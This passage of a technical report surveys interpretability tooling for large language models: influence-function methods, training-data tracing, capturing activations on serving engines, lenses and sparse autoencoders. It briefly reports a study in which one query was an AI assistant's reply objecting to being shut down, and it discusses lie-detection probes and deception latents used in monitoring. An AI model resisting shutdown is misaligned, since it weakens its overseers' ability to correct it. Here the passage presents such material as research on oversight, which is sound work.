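|---|---|---|---|
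| Full gradient | 16 GB | 16 PB | 5.8 million TB |
| Gradient projected to 65,536 numbers | 131 KB | 131 GB | 48 TB |

The program projects a gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix that has far fewer rows than columns. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that this approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, which the influence formula uses. The projection also shrinks the curvature matrix to at most 65,536 rows and columns.

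The projection loses weak influences. With a plain random projection to k numbers, the measured similarity of two unrelated gradients has a random error of about 1/√k, on a scale where identical directions score 1. For 65,536 numbers, the error is about 0.004. Larger training sets produce more high scores by chance. Among 365 million unrelated examples, about one would score above 0.023, so a real influence smaller than that can get lost among false ones.

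### From EK-FAC to TrackStar

Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic and the University of Toronto replaced the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. For each token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input activations and the gradient at its output. EK-FAC therefore builds each block from two much smaller matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients vary together. It then corrects each block by measuring the gradients' actual size along the block's main directions.

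In the hypothetical model, the full block for a feed-forward matrix with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs would have 5.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. EK-FAC stores about 1.1 billion values, which is manageable but still 4.8 times the number of weights in the layer. The heavy computation happens once per model, and each later query needs only matrix multiplications. This made EK-FAC orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries.

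The team applied it to models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters, but only to their feed-forward layers. To compute fewer training gradients, they either used a keyword search to select 10,000 candidates per query or compressed the query gradients so that hundreds of queries could share one pass over the data. In these passes they scanned at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens, a fraction of the pretraining data.

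The keyword search takes less compute, but it tends to miss passages that share a query's theme and few of its words. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a thematically similar scene from a novel, in which a spaceship's crew is about to leave the computer Hal behind, and it had few words in common with the reply.

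Retraining models to check their estimates would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared the estimates with the effect of nudging a trained model towards one example while holding its other outputs nearly fixed. On small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. They did not run this check on the larger models. Leaving out the attention layers may also reduce accuracy. In a test on a model with about 1.6 million parameters, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that this lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523, a loss the paper describes as acceptable.

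*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) used smaller models and did check its estimates against retraining. TRAK treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. This reduces the problem to logistic regression on projected gradients, where a good formula already exists for the effect of removing an example. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data, to even out differences caused by the training seed rather than by any example.

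Park and colleagues tested TRAK on image classifiers trained on datasets as large as ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images, and on language models of up to 300 million parameters. For each benchmark, they trained 500 models, five on each of 100 random halves of the training set, and measured how well the summed scores of the examples in each half predicted the ranking of the models' outputs. TRAK did about as well as a method that requires training thousands of models, and on two of the benchmarks it ran 100 to 1,000 times as fast.

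TRAK was much less accurate when it had to search a larger set of text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used it to look for sentences that state a given fact. They measured its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first result is always correct and 0.5 if the correct result always comes second. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 candidates and 0.001 with 19.6 million. Much of the failure came from details of how TRAK computes and scales its gradients.

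*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) presents LoGra, which reduces the memory needed to project gradients. An ordinary projection matrix from 8 billion numbers to about 4,000 would take up 128 TB. LoGra uses the same product structure as EK-FAC. It shrinks the input activations and the output gradients separately and multiplies only the small results, so its projection matrices take up about 1 GB and it never builds a full gradient.

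Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama 3 8B with one billion tokens of web text. On one A100 GPU, LoGra compared 79,004 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, while EK-FAC compared 12.2. Reading stored gradients instead of recomputing them made LoGra about 130 times faster, and larger batches of queries account for the rest of the speedup. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU-hours for 256 queries. At the speeds they report, LoGra would need about 59 hours to compute and store the gradients and less than two more to answer the queries. At their price of $4 per GPU-hour, LoGra would cost roughly $240 and EK-FAC $45,000. The stored gradients take up 3.5 TB, which costs about $2.50 a day.

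To check accuracy, they retrained small models, the largest of which was GPT-2, up to 1,800 times. LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other methods tested. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they could only read the top results and judge whether those texts resembled the model's answer. Many did, but this is weak evidence, partly because they had to assume that most of their web text was in Llama 3's training data.

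Chang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoided that problem by training their own 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a corpus of 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, searched all 365 million passages. Since training went through the corpus twice, computing a gradient for every passage took about half as much compute as the training did. The index was 87 TB, larger than in the table above, probably because it used four bytes per number. Comparing a query with every passage takes only about as much arithmetic as running the model over 3,000 tokens, but it requires reading the whole index.

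The paper doesn't report a speedup over earlier methods. Its main technical lesson is that long passages have large gradients and therefore rank high for almost any query. Scaling every gradient to the same size raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252. Reducing the weight of gradient components shared by all the test questions raised it further, to 0.338. Storing more numbers per passage would probably have helped too. Accuracy was levelling off at 65,536 numbers for models of up to one billion parameters but still rising for the largest, and the team lacked the memory to go further.

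To check TrackStar's accuracy, researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. On 5,415 factual questions, the average change was +2.11 percent for TrackStar's top ten passages and +0.83 percent for those found by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. Yet BM25 was far better at finding passages that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687. Some of TrackStar's passages seem to have raised the probability indirectly. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, which may have helped the model guess that Shumye was Ethiopian.

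Most work in 2026 has aimed to reduce the space needed to store gradients. *LoRIF* (2026) saves each projected gradient as a product of smaller matrices, which lets it cover a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a variant to trace a loss of safety back to training documents, and stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports more accurate rankings than other compression methods for the same disk space, on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small network to imitate influence rankings, which avoids computing a gradient for every example in a large collection. The one-bit method is tested against reference influence scores and Influcoder is trained on such scores, so any errors in them affect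 both the test results and Influcoder's rankings.

### Whether the estimates are right

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the network's width, the choice of test inputs, and weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments and their metrics because the reason for the fragility was still unclear.

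Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions answer a different question from retraining. The classical theory assumes that training has reached a single best set of parameters. A large network has many equally good sets, and its developers usually stop before reaching any of them. Most of the error came from this mismatch. What the formula does approximate, they argued, is the set of parameters θ that minimises

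average change in the outputs on the training data + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ is the current set of parameters, ε is a small extra weight on the example z, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from θ₀. They called the solution the proximal Bregman response function, after the Bregman divergence, which measures the change in outputs. It describes what would happen if the developer trained the finished model a little more on z while keeping it close to its present behaviour. The original formula still has a poor reputation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that it performs poorly in practice and presents this version as a remedy.

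The reply is a convincing account of what the formula computes, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether deleting a document and retraining would remove a behaviour. A document might matter because it changed the course of training early on, and Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such effects. Their accuracy check and TrackStar's extra training step both test how a document affects a model that is already trained. TRAK and LoGra were checked by retraining, but only on models with well under a billion parameters.

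### Matching the text instead

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for exact matches between a model's answer and its training text, rather than estimating how training examples influenced the answer. It was developed at the Allen Institute for AI for the institute's open OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens, about 29 times as many as TrackStar searched.

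The speed comes from a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the program looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in the sorted list. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup per starting position is enough, and the lookups can run in parallel. The program then keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents with BM25.

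Tracing a 458-token response took 4.46 seconds on average on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 40 TB of solid-state disks and no GPU. If tracing time is proportional to response length, the hypothetical service could trace all two million of its daily 100-token answers with no extra forward passes and about 23 such machines, not counting spare capacity for busy hours.

OLMoTrace shows whether and where a phrase appears in the training data. This helps users check whether an apparently original sentence is new, or find the web page behind a dubious claim. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output, or that the claim is true. A document without a match may still have influenced the output, since the model may have learned the same idea from different words.

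Small edits can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's, because every changed name interrupts the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions. Few passages matched the training data. Of the matching text, 86 percent was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 percent was in the decision, which is probably also the shortest part of the answer.

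## Reading activations from a model spread over many GPUs

Most of the other interpretability methods begin by recording a model's activations. On a small model this takes a few lines of code. Researchers write most models in the PyTorch library, which lets them attach a function called a hook to a chosen block. The hook runs each time the block produces an output and saves that output for later analysis.

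For years this convenience helped keep researchers working on small models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent. Far more capable open-weight models already existed, and the survey suggests engineering was part of what kept researchers from studying them. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory for its weights alone, so a researcher has to spread it over several machines before running any experiments. The survey drew its papers from a single literature review and predates most of the tools below.

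### Why hooks fail on a serving engine

Companies usually serve large models with a serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, which generates many more tokens per second than plain PyTorch code on the same GPUs. The optimisations that make these engines fast also break assumptions in research code.

Research code is written for a batch with one row per text and one column per position. A serving engine uses continuous batching, assembling a new batch for every forward pass from whatever work is waiting. One pass might contain a 400-token prompt from one user and the next token for each of 30 others. The engine concatenates these into a single list of 430 vectors, and a hook receives the list with no indication of which request each vector belongs to.

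Engines also cut long prompts into chunks so that one user's document doesn't delay other users' requests. If the engine cuts an 8,000-token prompt into four chunks, the hook runs four times, and the position count restarts at zero each time.

At two bytes per parameter, the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter chatbot takes up 140 GB, so it has to be split across several 80 GB GPUs. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every large weight matrix and computes a share of each block's output, and the GPUs then add their shares together. A hook that runs before the addition saves only one GPU's share, while one that runs after it saves an identical copy of the full output on every GPU. Attention heads need different treatment because each GPU computes only some of them and the engine never adds their outputs together. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (2026) describes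 a two-GPU run in which each GPU saved the data for its own heads and the researchers joined the two halves afterwards.

The pre-recorded execution graph is the most awkward obstacle. A forward pass consists of many small GPU programs called kernels, which the main processor (the CPU) normally launches one by one. Generating a single token takes so little GPU work that these launches take a noticeable share of the time, so engines record the whole sequence once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it without involving the CPU. An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so the replay skips it. Engineers have to switch the graphs off to use such hooks.

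Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, measured how much this slows generation. They added a fixed vector to the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple form of steering (changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations). Compared with vLLM without the added vector, the time between generated tokens rose by 154 percent with the research library NNsight and by 443 percent with TransformerLens. Their own system, OrigaMI, compiles the same operation into the graph and added 1.2 percent. The figures for the two libraries include all the speed lost by leaving vLLM's fast path, so most of the slowdown comes from how the model runs and very little from adding the vector.

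Some activations never reach the GPU's main memory. Engines compute attention with FlashAttention, which works through the text in small blocks on the chip and discards each block's attention scores after use. Blum and colleagues modified it to keep only scores above a chosen threshold. Each token's scores over the earlier tokens add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can exceed 0.01, however long the prompt. With prompts of 16,000 tokens, the modified version raised the time between tokens by 4.9 percent, compared with 22.7 percent for recomputing the scores separately.

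### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, which is called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which is called decode. During prefill, the GPUs can process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights from memory. Each decode step also requires reading all the weights they use, but produces only one token per request. Decode is therefore much slower per token, even though the arithmetic per token is about the same.

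Researchers can often avoid recording activations during decode. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Running the finished conversation through the model again as one long prompt therefore reproduces the activations from generation, apart from small rounding differences. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses this method to study how reasoning models decide whether to use a tool. It generates the text with vLLM, then collects the activations in one pass with hooks.

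Running the model again on all of a service's traffic would double the computation, but the extra pass runs at prefill speed and can wait until demand is low. This method can't be used for steering, or for a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) that has to stop a harmful answer before the user sees it.

### Goodfire's overnight run

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. It judged that this would take billions of tokens for a model of this size, whereas small models need tens of millions. Because Goodfire could prepare all the texts in advance, it needed only prefill and didn't have to generate text with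 the model.

Its engineers modified SGLang to record the residual stream at one layer, immediately after the layer adds the output of its feed-forward block. By then the eight GPUs that share the model have combined their results, so the complete vector can be read from a single GPU.

Copying the vectors straight from the GPU to the CPU's memory would stall the forward pass. The modified engine instead copies them to a staging buffer, a part of the GPU's own memory set aside beforehand, which is quick because the data stay on the GPU. Before the model continues, the engine also adds a small record to a queue, with the copy's location, the texts it came from and how to tell when it is complete.

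A separate CPU thread reads the queue and moves each copy, once it is complete, to pinned memory, a region of main memory that the operating system can't relocate. This lets the GPU's hardware transfer the data in the background while the next forward pass runs.

Another thread works out which token each vector belongs to. Suppose a capture contains 4,096 vectors. The first 1,000 are from the end of a document whose first 8,192 tokens came through in earlier chunks, and the rest are from the start of a second document. The 500th vector then belongs to token 8,692 of the first document, and the 1,500th to token 500 of the second. The thread splits the list at the boundary, adds the offset from the earlier chunks, labels each vector, and compresses the result before writing it to disk. Some of SGLang's internal fields, including the one for sequence lengths, mean different things in prefill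 and decode. Misreading one could attach activations to the wrong tokens without raising an error.

Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten nodes finished 3 billion tokens in just under six hours. At 100 tokens a second, Goodfire's example of naive throughput, the job would take 347 days. The company estimates that a less careful approach on the same ten nodes would take close to a week, which works out to roughly 500 tokens a second per node.

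The compressed activations take up about 33 TB, or 11 KB per token. Each node had to write only about 154 MB a second, which one ordinary solid-state disk can handle, so the volume of data was not the main difficulty for one layer.

Goodfire kept the job manageable by omitting some features. Its system doesn't support CUDA graphs, which mainly speed up decoding. It also doesn't record during decoding or gather activations that remain split across GPUs, such as those of individual attention heads. These omissions don't matter for collecting training data from prepared texts, but they would prevent the system from recording a live chatbot's answers as they appear. Goodfire doesn't report the same node's speed with recording off, so the overhead of recording is unknown.

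### How much data a GPU can send out

Recording more than one layer changes the problem. The table shows the uncompressed volume for the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per number.

| Saved for every token | Per token | Per day of traffic | At 14,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 16 KB | 16 TB | 0.23 GB a second |
| Residual stream, all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | 1.3 PB | 18 GB a second |
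| Residual stream and both blocks' outputs, all 80 layers | 3.9 MB | 3.9 PB | 55 GB a second |

The connection between a data-centre GPU and its host computer carries a few tens of gigabytes a second. The data rate in the last row is roughly at or above that limit, and few disks could keep up with it either.

Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, ran into this limit. Their system, DMI-Lib, resembles Goodfire's pipeline but also works during decoding. It copies activations to the staging buffer with a GPU kernel, which the engine can record in the CUDA graph and replay with the rest of the graph. In batch jobs with seven capture points per layer, DMI-Lib had an average overhead of 3.6 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for PyTorch hooks and 62.3 percent for NNsight. In live serving at moderate load, its average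 overhead was about 6 percent. When a model is split across GPUs, each GPU saves and labels its share of the activations, and the program that later reads the data joins the shares.

But when Yu and colleagues switched on all 325 capture points and ran only prompts, which produce activations fastest, the overhead rose to between 575 and 726 percent. A larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Operators can set DMI-Lib either to make the model wait for the transfer, which keeps the recording complete, or to stop recording some requests, which keeps the service fast. An audit would need the first setting. The second suits continuous monitoring, but its records should not be treated as a random sample, because one version of it drops the newest requests first.

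Recording activations can also change them. Engines merge neighbouring operations to save time, and a capture point between two operations prevents the merge, which changes the rounding. Yu and colleagues found that most capture points left the model's output bit-for-bit identical. Capture points on the queries and keys, the vectors used to compute attention scores, changed the output slightly at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit.

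### Plug-ins for a team's own GPUs

*vLLM-lens*, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a plug-in that modifies the vLLM serving engine so that research teams don't have to. Users ask for activations, or supply a steering vector, through an extra setting on an ordinary request. The plug-in looks up where each request begins and ends in vLLM's combined batch and applies the operation only to that request's vectors, so one batch can mix requests that need different operations. It records the residual stream from only one of the GPUs that share a layer, because the others hold the same copy, but steering has to change every copy.

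The plug-in's developers timed 1,000 answers from OPT-30B, an older 30-billion-parameter model from Facebook, while recording one layer's residual stream for every token. The plug-in was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, the standard research library for running open models, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20 percent slower than vLLM running without recording. That slowdown is far larger than DMI-Lib's, but it is unlikely to matter to a researcher who would otherwise use TransformerLens.

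The developers caution that they ran the test on the computing cluster for which they had tuned the plug-in, which may favour it. The plug-in was also 10.6 times faster than the version of NNsight that runs on vLLM, but in a provisional test, a newer NNsight then in development matched it on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The developers didn't test NNsight's remote service. But they expect the benchmark to understate the plug-in's advantage in realistic audits, where different requests in a batch need different operations.

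The plug-in also runs on models that span several machines. Testing three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations took just under two minutes with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two GPUs, and under four and a half minutes with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on sixteen. The larger model used about 18 times as much GPU time.

The plug-in trades flexibility for this speed. It handles only the residual stream, and anyone who wants another capture point has to edit its source code. *vLLM Hook*, a similar plug-in, also covers the queries and keys. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), vLLM Hook now builds recording into the CUDA graphs by default, and ordinary PyTorch hooks are still available when the graphs are switched off.

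Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, released interp-engine as open source in August 2026. The engine is based on vLLM and provides 34 standard capture points with the same names in every model family. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) claims more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the accompanying demonstration, which displays the model's internal states as it writes, interp-engine finished about 7 times sooner. The gap between the two speedups may come from batching, since an engine gains most when it handles many requests at once. Lin also reports checking the outputs of more than 50 models against other tools and finding errors in some of those tools. Such checks are useful because a misplaced hook can yield plausible but wrong data. All these figures come from the tool's maker.

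### Sending the experiment to the model

All these plug-ins require the researcher to have enough GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service for researchers who don't. It keeps large open-weight models loaded on its servers, and researchers send it experiments to run on those models.

Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, in code that looks like ordinary PyTorch. Before running the code, NNsight converts it into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points where they read from or write to the model. The server running the model inserts these operations into its forward pass and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how, for very large models such as Llama 3.1 405B, the server applies the operations across all the GPUs that share the model and gathers the results. The researcher's code doesn't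 have to handle the splitting.

Sending the experiment to the model is much faster than sending the activations to the researcher. For a 400-token prompt, one layer of the hypothetical model's residual stream takes up 6.6 MB and all 80 layers take up 524 MB. Downloading all the layers would take nearly nine seconds at about 60 MB a second, the connection speed in a test by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. They compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which the user has to download activations, edit them and send them back. The two were about equally fast at running a model normally, but NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run into another to see how the output changes.

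NDIF users share a copy of the model, so NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and doesn't let users change the model's parameters. This prevents one experiment from corrupting another. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, lets users run arbitrary code, so it has to give each user a separate copy of the model. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, NDIF saved time on those with about 3 billion or more, because the researcher didn't have to load the model. The network delay was roughly the same for all model sizes.

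NNsight performed badly in the tests by Blum and by Yu, but those measured overhead on a fast production service, which matters little to someone running a few hundred prompts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same patching experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with NNsight and three other research libraries, and all four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. The choice of engine, by contrast, can make a tenfold difference.

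Remote access also makes simpler tools possible. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a web page where non-experts can patch models that run elsewhere. In its example, the user drags the activation for "Tower" from one prompt onto another that reads "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. Neither PatchLens nor NDIF helps with closed models such as Claude or GPT-4, unless their owners offer such a service.

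### Turning activations into words

The logit lens is one way to interpret activations once they have been collected. It applies the model's final output step to an activation from the middle of the model. The resulting scores indicate the model's tentative token prediction at that layer.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, made it practical to read activations from a model spread over four GPUs. Their tool records all the layers in a single pass, while an existing tool that they rebuilt for comparison runs the model again for every layer. Their tool keeps only the newest token's vectors at each step and computes the vocabulary scores at the end. Computing the scores last saves memory because an activation in Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers, while a set of scores has about 128,000, one for each token in the vocabulary. For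 1,500 tokens and 80 layers, the recorded vectors take up 1.97 GB for each type of activation.

The paper reports up to 7 times less memory and 41 times more speed. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the speed test, has 32 layers, so avoiding the repeated passes could account for most of the speed gain. The paper claims 20 to 100 tokens a second, but its tables show about 17 to 28. One caption still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results, and the steering results for the 32-layer model include layers 35 and 62. Even if the reported speeds are accurate, 21 tokens a second is suitable for inspecting single answers, but processing Goodfire's 3 billion tokens at that rate would take four and a half years.

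The logit lens can also mislead, because earlier layers don't necessarily represent information in the form that the output step expects. A trained lens corrects for this with a matrix L and a vector b:

scores = W × norm(L h + b)

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's own final rescaling, and W is its output matrix. Training adjusts L and b until the scores match the model's final prediction. This needs no labeled data, but L has 67 million entries for activations of width 8,192. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) wanted 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, six per layer plus two more. With full matrices, the lenses would together have 32 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model.

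Their system, OmniLens, restricts the matrix to the form

L = I + (α/r) B A

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, α is a fixed scale, A has only r rows and B only r columns. With r = 64, each lens has 1.06 million parameters, 98.4 percent fewer than before, and the whole set has about 509 million. Training the lens in this form works much better than shrinking a full one afterwards. On GPT-2 Small, the trained version's error at the last layer was within 7 percent of the full lens's, while cutting a finished lens down to the same size raised the error by 54 percent.

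Training also takes a lot of memory, because every lens scores the whole vocabulary for every token. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried scoring only the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, and also adding a weighted random sample of the rest, which keeps the training signal correct on average. This table gives the error for GPT-2 Small as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's.

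| Tokens scored | Peak memory | Error, last layer | Error, first four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 1.019 |
| 512 likeliest | 4.8 GB | 0.050 | 1.631 |
| 256 likeliest and 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 1.062 |

The least resource-intensive option is good enough for the last layer but poor for the early ones. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a full-size set of lenses was too large to train, but scoring the whole vocabulary would have fitted in memory, so the smaller matrices made that run possible. Without full-size lenses for comparison, there is no direct check of how much the smaller matrices reduced accuracy at that scale. Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran eight training steps on Llama 3.1 405B with 96 GPUs. This shows that the software runs on a model of that size, but eight steps are far too few to produce useful lenses.

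With lenses at many points in an 8-billion-parameter model, the team measured how visible toxic language was at each type of component, then edited each type to reduce it. Editing tended to work less well where toxicity was more visible (a correlation of −0.43). The feed-forward blocks' outputs showed the least toxicity, yet editing them reduced it most. Editing the inputs to the same blocks, where toxicity was easy to see, made the model more toxic. This is one behaviour in one model, but it gives users of residual-only tools a reason not to assume that the most convenient place to read a behaviour is also the right place to change it.

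## Sparse autoencoders on large models

A lens translates an activation into the next words it points towards. But activations also carry information that no single next word expresses, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug. A team that suspects an activation carries such information can train a probe on labelled examples to detect it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to work out what each direction stands for.

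Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A space with 8,192 dimensions can hold only 8,192 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold millions that are close to right angles. An SAE is meant to recover the directions the model uses.

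### Encoder, decoder and loss

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes one number for each latent (each direction in the dictionary):

f(x) = ReLU(W x + b)

Here x is the activation, W and b are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and c is a constant vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise

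‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to the strength of each active latent, which pushes most latents to zero. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every fᵢ and doubling every dᵢ, with no change to the reconstruction.

The L1 penalty also makes the active latents too weak. Suppose that the right strength for a latent is 10, its direction has length 1, and λ is 2. Minimising (10 − f)² + 2f gives f = 9. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with an encoder that keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

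f(x) = TopK(W(x − c))

The loss is then only the reconstruction error, and the engineer sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Google DeepMind prefers a third design, JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

### The cost of running one

For the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, an encoder with one million latents on one layer has 8.2 billion weights. At two operations per weight, it adds 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or about 12 percent of a forward pass. The decoder adds almost no operations if the program multiplies only the directions of the active latents. Multiplying the whole decoder matrix doubles the added operations.

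| Latents computed for every token | Encoder size at two bytes per weight | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen latents, one layer | 1.6 MB | 0.00001 |
| 1 million, one layer | 16 GB | 0.12 |
| 34 million, one layer | 550 GB | 3.9 |
| 1 million on each of 80 layers | 1.3 TB | 9.4 |

The first row is possible because a ReLU or JumpReLU latent depends only on its own row of W. A company that wants to watch 100 latents can discard the other 999,900. This doesn't work with TopK, where a latent's value depends on whether it is among the k largest, so the company would have to compute all of them or substitute a fixed threshold.

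With overhead limited to 10 percent, the company could run the full set of 80 SAEs on about 21,000 of its two million daily requests. Memory may be the tighter limit, since the 80 encoders take up nine times as much space as the model.

### From one layer of Claude to every layer of Gemma

Until 2024, researchers had mostly trained SAEs on small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was then selling. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, partly because the stream is narrower than the feed-forward block and so takes less computation.

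"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of steps, so the paper used smaller runs to find the best split between the two for a given amount of compute. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

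Some latents had clear meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others corresponded to errors in code or to deception. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the deception latents, because a model can represent the concept of deception without deceiving anyone.

Most latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The share of dead latents rose from 2 percent in the smallest SAE to 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest. Going from 4 to 34 million latents therefore took eight times as much computation per step but yielded only about four times as many working latents.

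Gao and colleagues at OpenAI largely solved this problem a month later. Under TopK, a latent that never ranks among the k largest gets no gradient and can't recover. They added a second loss that trains dead latents to predict what the live ones miss, and they initialized each latent's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction. Up to 90 percent of latents died without such measures, but only 7 percent died in an SAE of 16 million latents trained with them on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. That left about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size.

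Gao and colleagues tested the reconstructions by substituting them for the real activations while GPT-4 ran. The SAE scored 98.2 percent on a common scale where 0 percent means replacing the activations with zeros and 100 percent means no damage. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. They also found that a model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstructions would need only 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. So the SAE loses a good deal of the information the model uses, and an engineer monitoring a live service should read the latents separately and leave the real activations in place.

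Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much computation. Larger models also need more latents to reach the same error.

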